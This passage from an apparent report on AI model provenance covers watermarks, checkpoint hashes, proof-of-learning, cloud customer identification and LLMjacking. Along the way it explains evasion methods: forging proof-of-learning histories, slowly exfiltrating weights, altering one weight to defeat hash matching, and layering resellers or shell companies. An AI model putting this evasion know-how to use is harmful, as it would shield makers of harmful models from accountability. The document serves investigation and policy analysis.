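The code has to be much longer than the number of recipients alone would require. Ten bits are enough to give 1,000 recipients different codes, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if fine-tuning destroyed the mark and left random bits, the developer would still read one of the 1,000 issued codes about 98% of the time, and would accuse an innocent recipient. With 64 bits, the chance of a false match falls to about 1 in 20,000 trillion:

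1,000 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

A developer would want to accept a match even if a few bits are damaged, which makes false matches more likely but still very rare. SIMPRINT uses an error-correcting code for this purpose. *From Bits to Beliefs* tests SIMPRINT as a way to recognise a model, but a developer could presumably use the same kind of code to number individual copies.

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the weights differ, and may be able to damage the marks there. More basically, a mark identifies a copy, not the person who leaked it. If a hacker steals a customer's copy, the mark will lead to the customer. If a hundred of the customer's employees could open the file, investigators still have to find out which of them took it.

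The copy of Mistral's "Miqu" model that leaked in January 2024 was marked. Some people suspected Mistral from the start, and VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes speculation that the company had leaked the model on purpose. The model's quality encouraged this speculation. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the company's best open model, in most early tests.

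Outsiders could not have traced Miqu to Mistral by testing its weights. When Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu with Llama 2 70B, the p-value was too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, while a comparison with Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.571. This confirmed that Miqu derived from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already said, but many other companies could also have retrained Llama 2. To connect the file to Mistral, outsiders would have needed to compare it with the company's private weights.

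Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly" to early customers, so a list of recipients might not have narrowed the search much. The watermark may have led Mistral to the customer whose employee leaked the model, or the employee might have confessed.

Some leaks leave no weights file to test. For example, the reported access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 did not require copying the weights, so only access records could help trace it.

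If someone did take a file, the developer can search its own storage and network logs. It should first work out which checkpoint leaked, because the theft must have happened between the saving of that checkpoint and the file's appearance online. A hash will identify the checkpoint if the leaked file is an exact copy. If someone has compressed the file, comparing weights can still work. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

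The transfer itself can be very quick. The 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model come to 1,120 gigabits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second:

1,120 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds

So a thief could copy the whole 140-gigabyte model in under two minutes, and a flow log that groups traffic into ten-minute records might show the entire theft in a single record. A theft this fast is hard to stop but fairly easy to find afterwards, if the company kept the log. A thief who spread the copying over 30 days would average less than half a megabit per second. No single record would then look unusual, and investigators would have to add up the month's traffic to each outside address.

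Investigators can detect a slow theft more directly from storage logs. Developers usually split large models into many files, and a thief needs all of them. An account that read every file once, over several weeks, would deserve attention. But a company's own servers also read every file whenever they load the model, so investigators would have to rule out those routine reads. If the thief took the files from a server that had already loaded them, the log would show only a routine read by the company's software.

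## From a model to the training job that produced it

Once investigators know a harmful model's parent, they can ask compute providers which customers ran a job in the relevant weeks that could have produced the harmful model. The answers may rule out most customers but will usually leave far more than one. To identify the right job, investigators need evidence that connects it to the model file.

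### Narrowing the search

Fine-tuning a model requires a copy of it, so the job probably started after the parent's release. It must have finished before the new file first appeared online. If the parent came out on 3 March and the earliest known upload is from 22 April, the job probably ran within those 50 days. A mistake about the upload date does little harm, because finding an earlier copy only shortens the period. A mistake about the start date is more serious, because a maker with early access to the parent could have finished the job before 3 March, and investigators would miss it.

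Investigators can then estimate how much computation the job needed from the numbers of parameters and tokens. They can read the number of parameters from the file, but they have to guess the number of tokens. If they guess 50 million and the maker used only 5 million, they will look for a job ten times too big. The safest approach is therefore to set a low minimum for computation and remove only accounts that rented too little processor time, or processors with too little memory. All big customers stay on the list, since a small job could be part of a much larger bill. If the provider kept readings from its hardware, a classifier could also remove jobs that probably weren't training.

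The model's published configuration files sometimes give the version of the training software, which can help narrow down when the model was trained, and occasionally a folder path that includes a username. But the maker can edit these files and could easily plant a false username.

There may also be no training job to find. Merging two models takes no training, and some methods of removing a model's safety training edit the weights directly. For a small model, a good laptop can do either.

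### Why most flagged jobs are innocent

Suppose 5,000 jobs at one provider fit the size and dates, and one of them produced the model. Investigators have a test that flags the true job 90% of the time and an innocent job 1% of the time. On average it will flag:

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true jobs

4,999 × 0.01 ≈ 50 innocent jobs

The chance that any particular flagged job is the right one is then:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 50) ≈ 1.8%

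The test correctly clears 99% of innocent jobs, but there are so many of them that the false alarms far outnumber the one correct result. The real figure could easily be lower, because the calculation assumes the true job is on the list. If there is only a 50% chance that the maker used this provider, the figure falls to about 0.9%. If investigators ask 20 similar providers the same question, they can expect about 1,000 false alarms.

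With a second test that had the same error rates, only about 0.5 innocent jobs would be flagged by both tests, and a job flagged by both would have a 62% chance of being the right one. These figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers that use the same power readings would tend to flag the same innocent customers. A record that the account had downloaded the parent model would be a more independent second test.

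A hash match changes the calculation because false alarms practically disappear. Suppose each of the 5,000 jobs saved 100 checkpoints, and the provider has a SHA-256 hash of every one. The chance that any of these 500,000 hashes matches the published file by accident is:

500,000 ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷²

The hash test might still miss the job that trained the model most of the time, because makers often compress or convert a model before publishing it, which changes its hash. But if the test did find a match, investigators could be almost certain that the account had held the same file, even if the test found only 20% of the jobs it was looking for.

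A matching hash shows that a customer had the model file but doesn't prove that the customer made it. Once a model is online, other customers may download it to their own rented machines, and their copies will match too. Only a hash from before the first public upload is strong evidence, and even then the customer could have received the file from a friend, or could be a developer whose unpublished model somebody stole.

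### Evidence that survives deletion

A careful maker will delete the rented machine and its files as soon as the job is done. The table shows what might be left.

| Evidence | What it could show | If the customer deletes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash | The account held this exact file | Survives only if someone kept it separately from the file |
| Stored copy of the weights | The account held this model or a close relative | Lost, unless a backup remains |
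| Training logs and scripts | Which parent and data the job used | Lost from the rented machine, but an outside logging service may have a copy |
| Upload record | The account sent the file to the sharing site | The site's own log survives, but the customer's flow log may not |
| Bills and scheduler records | A job of a suitable size ran | Survive, because the provider holds them |

Storage services already calculate checksums, short codes similar to hashes, to detect damaged files. They normally keep a checksum with the file it describes, so deleting the file also deletes the checksum.

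Without a hash, the upload may be the best evidence. If a job ended at 14:10, the machine sent out 16 gigabytes at 14:30, and a 16-gigabyte model appeared on the sharing site at 14:45, few other jobs will match that timing and size. The site's log may also contain the sender's IP address, which the compute provider can match to an account.

If a copy of the weights survives, investigators can subtract the shared parent model's weights from both that copy and the published model, then run a provenance test on the two differences.

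Even without any weights, investigators can use training logs to connect a model to one particular run. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a method that looks for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. They compared two versions of the model Pythia 6.9B, trained separately on similar data. The version from the run in question correlated clearly with that run's data order, while the other showed almost no correlation. Investigators may not need a full log, because they can reconstruct the order from the data, the script and the random seed number that determined the shuffling. With a false-match threshold of one in a million, testing 5,000 unrelated jobs would produce about 0.005 false matches on average.

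The method can also use the order of examples within a later stage of training. But a harmful fine-tune may have only a few thousand examples, which is probably too few unless the fine-tune leaves much stronger traces.

Finding harmful training data in an account is weaker evidence than finding the order for the training job. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that statistical tests can't reliably tell whether a model was trained on a specific record, particularly if the model is large.

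### Proof-of-learning

Even with the whole training script and its data, investigators usually can't reproduce a model file exactly by running the job again. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues trained an image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same starting weights, data order and settings. Processors introduce tiny random differences into each step, and these build up. The repeat ended 95.5% as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. After a single step, the difference was only about 0.1% of that distance.

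Software settings that reduce the randomness lowered the figure from 95.5% to 57%, but they slowed training and made the classifier less accurate. They didn't help on a larger classifier.

Jia and colleagues therefore proposed checking short stretches of training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples used in between, and hashes of those examples. The developer encrypts this record for the person who will check it, signs it, and can have it timestamped. The checker loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training that followed, and compares the result with the next saved set. If the difference is within a chosen tolerance, that stretch passes.

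To save time, the checker repeats only the largest changes in each pass through the data, since a forged record is likely to contain sudden jumps. The checker also tests whether the starting weights look random. In the experiments, the smaller classifier failed this test after about seven steps of training, so a thief couldn't easily pass off a finished model as a random starting point. A fine-tune doesn't start from random weights, so its developer needs a proof for the parent model too.

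The method adds little computation to training, but it can take a lot of storage. Fifty checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 7 terabytes. Developers who already save a checkpoint after every pass through the data may need no extra storage.

Later in 2021, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, described how someone with only the finished weights and the training data could forge a training history for them. The forger invents a starting point close to the finished weights and fills in checkpoints along a straight line between the two. The forger then alters the training examples until training on them barely moves the weights. If the checkpoints are close enough together, every gap between them falls within the checker's tolerance, and the forgery takes much less computation than real training.

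Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on lenient settings. It had worked on one dataset with checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of 10%, but failed when they made both the interval and the tolerance about ten times smaller. They then produced forgeries that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation. Hardware noise makes some tolerance unavoidable, and forgers can hide false steps within that tolerance. Checking only the largest changes also lets a forger steer the checker towards genuine steps. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training works.

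### Proofs about the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made this kind of forgery harder by linking the random seed to the data. The developer hashes the training examples, and the hash determines the starting weights and the order in which the examples are used. Changing a single example changes the order completely, so a forger can't adjust the examples to suit a false history.

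Choi and colleagues also found a way to check a record without repeating much of the training. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen, so the checker can test whether the model at each checkpoint does best on the examples that supposedly came just before. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. They estimate that the new checks take about 1.3% of the original computation, using 1% of the examples. Because the checks measure predictions, small differences in the weights caused by hardware should matter less. The checker still has to repeat any suspicious stretch of training, with a tolerance for noise.

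Secretly added data is harder to detect, since the checker can't test the model on examples the developer never declared. Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code to one stretch of training for GPT-2, a small language model. The code made up 5% of the data, or about 25 million tokens. The weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the stretch confirmed that something was wrong. But a smaller addition confined to a few stretches could escape detection. This is a serious weakness when checking for harmful models, because a developer may need only a small amount of harmful data.

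The seed method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, because the data is generated during training and the developer can't hash it beforehand.

### Snapshots saved by the chips

Under these methods, the developer creates all the records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that the processors create some of them. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would hash the part of the model in the chip's memory and save the result where the customer couldn't alter it. The developer would have to keep the matching weights and a full training record. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, ask the developer to explain each hash, and test the explanations with methods like those of Jia and colleagues.

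In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. That is plenty for a huge training run. For 60,000 processors working for 48 days:

60,000 × 48 × 0.1 = 288,000 snapshots

But for a harmful fine-tune that takes eight processors two hours:

8 × (2 ÷ 24) × 0.1 ≈ 0.07 snapshots

The fine-tune would have only about a 6% chance of leaving at least one snapshot. Taking snapshots more often would improve the odds, but the chips must pause for each one, which slows everyone's work.

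Smaller training runs take more inspections to catch. Shavit calculated that catching a run the size of GPT-3's among 100,000 Nvidia H100s would take about 24,300 chip inspections a year, compared with 771 for a run about 30 times larger. Shavit explicitly leaves out small training runs and fine-tuning on consumer hardware, and acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

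Even if a snapshot of the weights happened to be captured during training, it would be hard to use without the developer's help. The weights change at every step, so a hash from the middle of training won't match the published file. Investigators would need the full snapshot or the training record to connect the hash to that file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium, with a timescale of one to five years.

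### Newer methods

More recent research has reduced the computation needed for proofs of training and made them harder to fake. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs alongside training and writes a signed log of every step. Each entry contains a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, and hashes of the data. The software also repeats a random sample of steps during training. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, it made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory.

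Liu and Sharma's method can detect added data as well as missing data. In their main tests, the software repeated 1% of steps. At that rate, the chance that it repeats none of 100 dishonest steps is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 500 dishonest steps, this falls to 0.7%, so the method is much better at catching a sustained deception than a brief one. It also works only if the developer cannot tamper with the logging software, which runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the software's code to protect it, but they describe this protection as an engineering assumption. Also in 2026, *OVIG* addressed the problem of repeating steps on different hardware. It compares the direction and size of the changes that training makes, and allows for the differences that hardware produces even when the developer is honest.

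A cryptographic proof needs no tolerance. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights. But these proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on a fairly small image model. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural place to start, because some methods leave the large base model fixed and train only a small add-on.

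Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving how well a finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, an auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model performs on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. Such a proof could show that a model refuses dangerous requests, but not which training job produced it.

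### Who benefits from these proofs

All of these methods require someone to prepare before or during training. A developer who expects to face accusations has a good reason to prepare, but a person who plans to release a harmful model anonymously doesn't. Shavit suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That could work for a known company legally required to keep records, but not when investigators don't know whom to ask. Most of the 5,000 customers in the earlier example would have no training records to show simply because nobody had told them to keep any.

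The same tests could still be useful if investigators seize a suspect's files. Saved checkpoints and a list of the training data would let them repeat part of the training and see whether it leads towards the published model. A suspect who had no warning would also have had little time to forge a training history. But investigators would already have found the suspect by then, so the tests would only strengthen an existing case.

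### The dispute over Solar Open

In January 2026 the South Korean company Upstage used its training records to answer an accusation of copying. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the competitor Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily reports that Ko pointed to a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside a model.

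The accusation threatened Upstage's place in a state-funded project to build Korean models from scratch. Digital Today reported that five teams were competing and that the organisers were due to eliminate one that month.

Upstage responded the next day with a live-broadcast public session in Seoul. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented internal training logs, checkpoints and experimental data. These are the right kinds of record for such a case. Early checkpoints matter most, as in the Pangu dispute, because they should have closely resembled GLM if Upstage had started from it.

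A company's presentation is weaker than the checks Jia and colleagues designed, because the company chooses what to show. A stronger test would let an outsider pick a stretch of training at random and repeat it.

The original accusation also rested on a misleading statistic. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that the first analysis relied on a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. But LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together in many models, so even unrelated models can score highly. For two independent lists with average m and standard deviation s:

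cosine similarity ≈ m² ÷ (m² + s²)

With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, this gives:

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.99

Two unrelated models could reach a score of 0.99 without any copying. In its revised analysis, Sionic AI accepts that the score means little without scores from other pairs of models for comparison. Kevin Ko, a researcher at the Korean technology company Kakao, had also concluded that Solar Open didn't derive from GLM.

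Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that the plagiarism dispute ended with an official apology, and that people in the industry wanted a scientific and transparent system for checking such claims. Upstage could answer within a day because it was a known company with its records at hand. An anonymous maker has no reputation to defend and would gain nothing by releasing its records.

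### What a provider could store cheaply

A compute provider could make later searches much easier by keeping a hash of every large model file that leaves its storage service. Each record would need only the hash, file size, time and account, perhaps 200 bytes in all, so even ten million files a day would produce only 2 gigabytes of records. Calculating the hashes would take more resources than storing them. At a gigabyte a second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model would take 140 seconds, although the provider could do this while transferring the file.

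If a harmful model then appeared online, the provider could look up its hash and check whether any account had held the file. The record would remain even after the customer deleted everything else. In the earlier example of 5,000 jobs, a single lookup could help more in finding the source than any test of hardware readings.

The main weakness is that the maker can easily avoid a match by changing one weight after downloading the file. Hashing each part of the model separately would help, since the unchanged parts would still match, but compressing the whole model would prevent those matches too. A provider could instead store a fingerprint that survives compression, but it would have to read the weights rather than just hash the file, and customers with valuable models might well object.

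Some files would also never pass through the storage service. A maker could send the model straight from a rented machine over an encrypted connection, and the provider couldn't read the file. To hash it before encryption, the provider would need to run software inside the rented machine, which current terms of service generally don't allow. Makers could also move to a provider that doesn't keep hashes, or train at home. Shavit considers it unethical to extend this kind of monitoring to personal computers.

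Privacy is another objection. Anyone who has a file can use its hash to find out who else has it, although the hash doesn't reveal what is in an unknown file. If the database covered all files, a government could use it to find a journalist who had stored a leaked document. Limiting the database to large files in common model formats would reduce that danger, but a maker could then keep a model out of the database by putting its weights in an encrypted archive.

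## From an account to a person: customer identification and where it fails

Once investigators know which account ran a training job or an attack, they still have to find out who was using it. This is easier if the cloud company checked the customer's identity. Customer identification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, covers both collecting and checking a customer's details. Cloud companies usually collect details for billing, but many don't check them against a passport or a company register.

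### What an unverified account reveals

In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked the public how cloud companies identified their customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), respondents said there was no standard set of sign-up details, although providers normally required an email address and a means of payment. Even details that the provider hasn't verified can lead to a person, usually through another company's records.

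| Detail | Where it can lead | How a customer can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | The email company's records, perhaps including a recovery phone number | Open the email account under a false name |
| Payment card | The bank that issued the card | Use a stolen or prepaid card |
| IP address | The internet provider's customer at that moment | Connect through a proxy or someone else's computer |

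The payment card can be the best lead, because banks have to check their customers' identities. If someone signs up under a false name but pays with their own card, investigators can seek the real name from the bank. If the card was stolen, the bank's records will lead to its owner, who is another victim.

Verification adds a checked legal name. For a company, it can also add the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Investigators can then start with a name instead of first asking an email company, a bank and an internet provider for records.

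### Executive Order 13984

US policy on identifying cloud customers began with concern about foreign hackers, not AI. Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Robert O'Brien (2021), then national security adviser, said the order closed a longstanding security loophole.

Trump reasoned that foreign attackers rent American servers, then switch to others and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers of American cloud services make the attackers even harder to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* adds that attackers use American servers to make their traffic look domestic.

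If an attacker rents a server for three days and investigators need three weeks to get the records, the server's contents will probably be gone, but the provider could still have the identity details it checked at sign-up. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers.

Under the order, providers would have to record each foreign customer's name, national identification number, address, payment details, email address and phone number. They would also have to record which IP addresses the customer used to access or manage the account, and when. If an account holder later claims that someone else was using the account, the IP records may be more useful than a passport.

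The order also provided for restrictions or bans on particular foreign persons involved in abuse and on customers in countries where such abuse is common.

### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department published its proposal on 29 January 2024, after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had added duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training. The proposal covered American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was responsible for the proposal, estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure includes every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

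A model provider that only answers prompts would probably have been outside the definition, because its customers don't run their own software on its machines. Someone who used a hosted model in an attack might therefore have faced no identity check unless they also rented a server.

Providers would have collected most of the details in Trump's order. The bureau dropped national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. Providers could have verified a customer with documents or by other methods, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would also have needed procedures for refusing, restricting or closing accounts they couldn't verify.

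If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify anyone who had substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it. If five people each owned 20%, none of them would have met the ownership threshold, so the provider would have had to work out which of them was in control.

American resellers would have had the same duties as providers, though they could have adopted a provider's identification programme instead of designing their own. Foreign resellers would have needed a programme that met the same standards. If a foreign reseller failed to fix problems with its programme, the American provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. But the foreign reseller would apparently have kept its ordinary customers' identity records itself, so investigators would have needed its cooperation.

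Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The bureau defined training to include fine-tuning, but the duty would have applied only to models that met technical conditions the bureau had not yet published.

The 2021 order still appears to be in force, but the proposed rule does not seem to have been finalized. *House Document 119-13*, a presidential message to the U.S. Congress that convened in January 2025, cites the order in connection with the continuing national emergency over cyberattacks. In May 2026, a public database of AI laws still listed the proposal as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

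The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes Biden's AI order as "now-repealed". The AI training reports and the specific duties concerning foreign resellers came from that order. The 2021 order still gives the Commerce Department a basis for requiring identity checks on foreign customers, including those who sublet a server.

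Export controls give American cloud companies a separate reason to find out about some customers. Kharon, a risk research company, reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 about cloud services used to train or run models for parties headquartered in China. Companies may need a licence if they know the work has links to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but this doesn't require them to check the identity behind every foreign account.

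### The objections and the replies

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, argued that a rule about foreign customers would in practice cover everyone, because providers can't tell which customers are foreign without checking them all. The objection seems fair. The bureau said that providers wouldn't have to verify Americans, but they would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American.

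But the coalition's suggested solution would have made the rule very easy to avoid. It wanted providers to be able to treat customers as American if they signed up from an American IP address, which a foreign attacker could get from a proxy service. It also wanted to exempt services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses, the kind that someone making a harmful fine-tune would be likely to use.

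The two sides' cost estimates were far apart. The bureau expected each check to take 20 minutes and cost $39, and put the total cost at between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The coalition pointed to a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The software trade association SIIA (2024) calculated that banks spent 5.2% of their revenue on know-your-customer compliance, and applied that share to the American cloud infrastructure industry:

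0.052 × $48.6 billion ≈ $2.5 billion a year

That is about 15 times the bureau's highest estimate. The figure may be too high, since a bank's review of a business client can be much more thorough than a check on someone renting a server. But the bureau assumed each firm would check no more than 1,000 new accounts a year, which seems very low for a large cloud company. Even at the bureau's own price per check, a company with a million new foreign customers would spend $39 million.

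Privacy was another concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that collecting sensitive information could make cloud companies attractive targets. Hackers could use stolen passport scans to pass identity checks elsewhere. The coalition added that people living under repressive governments have good reasons to want privacy. CDT and SIIA argued that sending customers' details to the Commerce Department would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which limits the government's access to such records.

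The most important objection was that the checks wouldn't work. The coalition quoted the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), an industry body, which concluded in September 2023 that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" their abuse of American infrastructure. NSTAC expected sophisticated attackers to get around the checks. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the ITIF likewise supported the government's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective.

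NSTAC was not neutral. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* reports that Amazon's chief security officer co-wrote its report and that Microsoft was represented on the committee. Amazon said the officer had acted as a committee member, and that the committee had approved the recommendations unanimously. A senior White House official replied that "in most industries, responsible companies understand who their customers are". Mark Montgomery, who had led the staff of a government commission on cybersecurity, wondered whether anyone in the cloud industry thought the industry needed higher standards.

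Other experts were less certain. Bryson Bort, founder of the security company SCYTHE, told The Record that identity checks add a step for attackers without solving the whole problem. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity official, thought the expense might be worthwhile but asked whether companies could identify malicious accounts in cheaper and less intrusive ways. The bureau's proposal partly allowed for this by exempting providers with good programmes for preventing abuse. An exemption might reduce attacks, but investigators would not have a verified name when an attack succeeded.

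### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

Checking a customer at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account a year later. LLMjacking, a term Sysdig coined, means using someone else's AI service without permission, often with a stolen key or password. Sysdig found an underground marketplace selling this access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) reported that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had seen attacks that left victims with six-figure cloud bills.

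Shivam (2026) describes a theft, covered in CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. A provider might notice such a sudden change in an account's behaviour, but a thief who sent one request a minute through a busy company's account would be much harder to spot.

Blackpanda's *LLMjacking* (2026) describes an attack on a logistics group in Singapore. A login for the group's cloud account had been on sale on a criminal marketplace for a month without the group knowing. The attacker took over an employee's logged-in session, gained administrator rights and used the account for AI computing. Blackpanda, which investigated the attack, thinks malware on an unmanaged device stole the session. The attacker left no malware on the group's systems and no way back in.

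An identity check at sign-up would have led investigators to the logistics group, a real company that had done nothing wrong. That would still help somewhat, because investigators could ask the group for its own logs and its employees' devices. Asking users for a security key at each login makes stolen passwords less useful, but it may not stop someone who takes over a session after login. Software that uses an API key normally doesn't go through a human login.

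Attackers can also look for accounts whose verified owners aren't paying attention and may have forgotten about them years ago. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen cloud accounts, many of them dormant.

A guilty customer can claim that someone stole the key. Investigators would then check whether the suspicious requests came from the customer's usual IP addresses and devices, and whether the customer disputed the bill. This evidence comes from login and payment records, so investigators may have it even if nobody verified the customer's identity.

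### False identities and shell companies

Verification helps most against invented names. If a provider checks identity documents properly, a customer who wants to hide their identity needs a convincing forgery, a real person's stolen documents or someone willing to open the account for them. NSTAC expected the market in stolen and fake identities to grow to meet this demand.

SIIA argued that false identities could make investigations harder. Investigators can dismiss an obviously fake name, but a stolen passport points them to an innocent person. However, some sign-up checks compare the document with a live image of the customer, so a fraudster who used a stolen passport might have left a picture of their own face. If they fooled the check with an artificial image, investigators would have another false lead.

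Shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business, create a similar problem. A provider can confirm that a company is on an official register without learning who controls it. The 2024 proposal's rules on beneficial owners addressed this, but a customer could still name a friend or a paid stand-in as the owner.

Cloud providers would also struggle to check a customer's answer. The coalition said that company ownership information is often not public and that providers rarely ask for it. Governments can collect it, but the Charity Security Network reports that in 2025 the US government did not enforce its rules on reporting beneficial owners. Without a reliable official record, a provider may have little to check the answer against.

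### Resellers and hosts abroad

A cloud provider that sells through resellers may have excellent records on a reseller but none on the reseller's customers, who use the provider's machines. According to NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023), law enforcement officials call this the "reseller problem". Some criminals choose resellers that ask for little proof of identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* warns that several layers of resellers can protect attackers further.

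Suppose a server has passed through three resellers, and each has an 80% chance of having an accurate record of its own customer. The chance that investigators can follow the records all the way is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Verification helps here only if it reaches the last reseller in the chain. A passport check on the first reseller would not verify the other two. The account-resale networks that Anthropic found would presumably have ignored any verification duty, since they were already using fraudulent accounts.

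If a foreign company holds the identity records and has no presence in the United States, investigators usually need help from its government. NSTAC notes that getting that help often takes longer than the attacker's operation, and that some countries offer no workable way to request it. Even if the company has verified a customer's name, the record may therefore be of no use to American investigators.

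Attackers can also rent directly from a foreign host that the rules don't cover. The 2024 proposal did not even cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries. SIIA and the coalition both warned that strict American checks would push customers towards foreign companies. They had a commercial interest in making this argument, but such a shift would also make tracing harder. Law enforcement officials told NSTAC that they can get evidence much faster from providers in the United States, so an attacker who moved abroad to avoid an identity check would leave fewer records within officials' reach.

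### Domestic customers

A rule limited to foreign customers does not verify the identity of an American who makes a harmful model. Under the 2021 order, a "United States person" includes any citizen or permanent resident, any company organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A foreign visitor renting processors from a Chicago hotel room would therefore count as a United States person.

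A foreign attacker could also set up an American company. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify the company's foreign beneficial owner, but the attacker could name an American as the owner instead. Verifying every customer would remove the incentive to pose as an American, but it would increase costs and privacy risks, and the attacker could still use a stand-in.

### Private processors and distributed training

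A maker who trains a model on their own processors has no cloud account to verify. An identity check would be more useful at the sharing site where they post the model. The coalition feared that the proposal's definition could cover almost any service that lets people upload content, which might have included sharing sites as well as family photo albums and blogs.

Large companies may also own enough processors to train frontier models without renting any. Cloud customer identification would not help investigators find such a company. They could instead examine records of equipment purchases and electricity use.

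A developer who does rent can spread the work over many small providers. If a training run on 60,000 processors were split equally among 60 companies, each would see a customer renting 1,000, less than 2% of the total. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the developer might stay below the computation threshold at every provider. The 2024 proposal had no such threshold for identity checks, so every American provider would still have had to check a foreign developer.

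The sites also have to exchange what they have learned, which takes time and leaves traces. If each site spent 112 seconds an hour sending a 140-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection, that would take up about 3% of its time:

112 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 3.1%

Such infrequent exchanges might make the training less effective. If a provider kept flow logs, they would show large, regular transfers to the other sites or to a central server. Investigators could use the addresses in those logs to move from one provider to the next.

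Using many providers can even make the developer easier to identify, because each new account is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the developer uses a false identity with ten providers, and each has a 30% chance of recording something that exposes it, such as a real payment card or home address. The chance that at least one provider does so is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

This assumes the mistakes are independent. If the developer has one good forged passport and one untraceable payment method, all ten providers may accept them. Investigators also have to find at least one of the providers before these records can help.

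### How much a verified name is worth

There is little direct evidence on how well identity checks prevent or expose abuse of cloud services. NSTAC, as quoted by the coalition, admitted that it "was not briefed on any rigorous studies" of methods for telling foreign abusers from domestic ones. The bureau acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a value on the proposal's benefits. NSTAC's pessimism and the White House's confidence therefore both rested mainly on judgement.

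NSTAC found that some criminals seek out resellers with weak checks. This suggests that stronger checks inconvenience them, but it also shows that they can go elsewhere. The effect of stronger checks on tracing depends on how those criminals respond.

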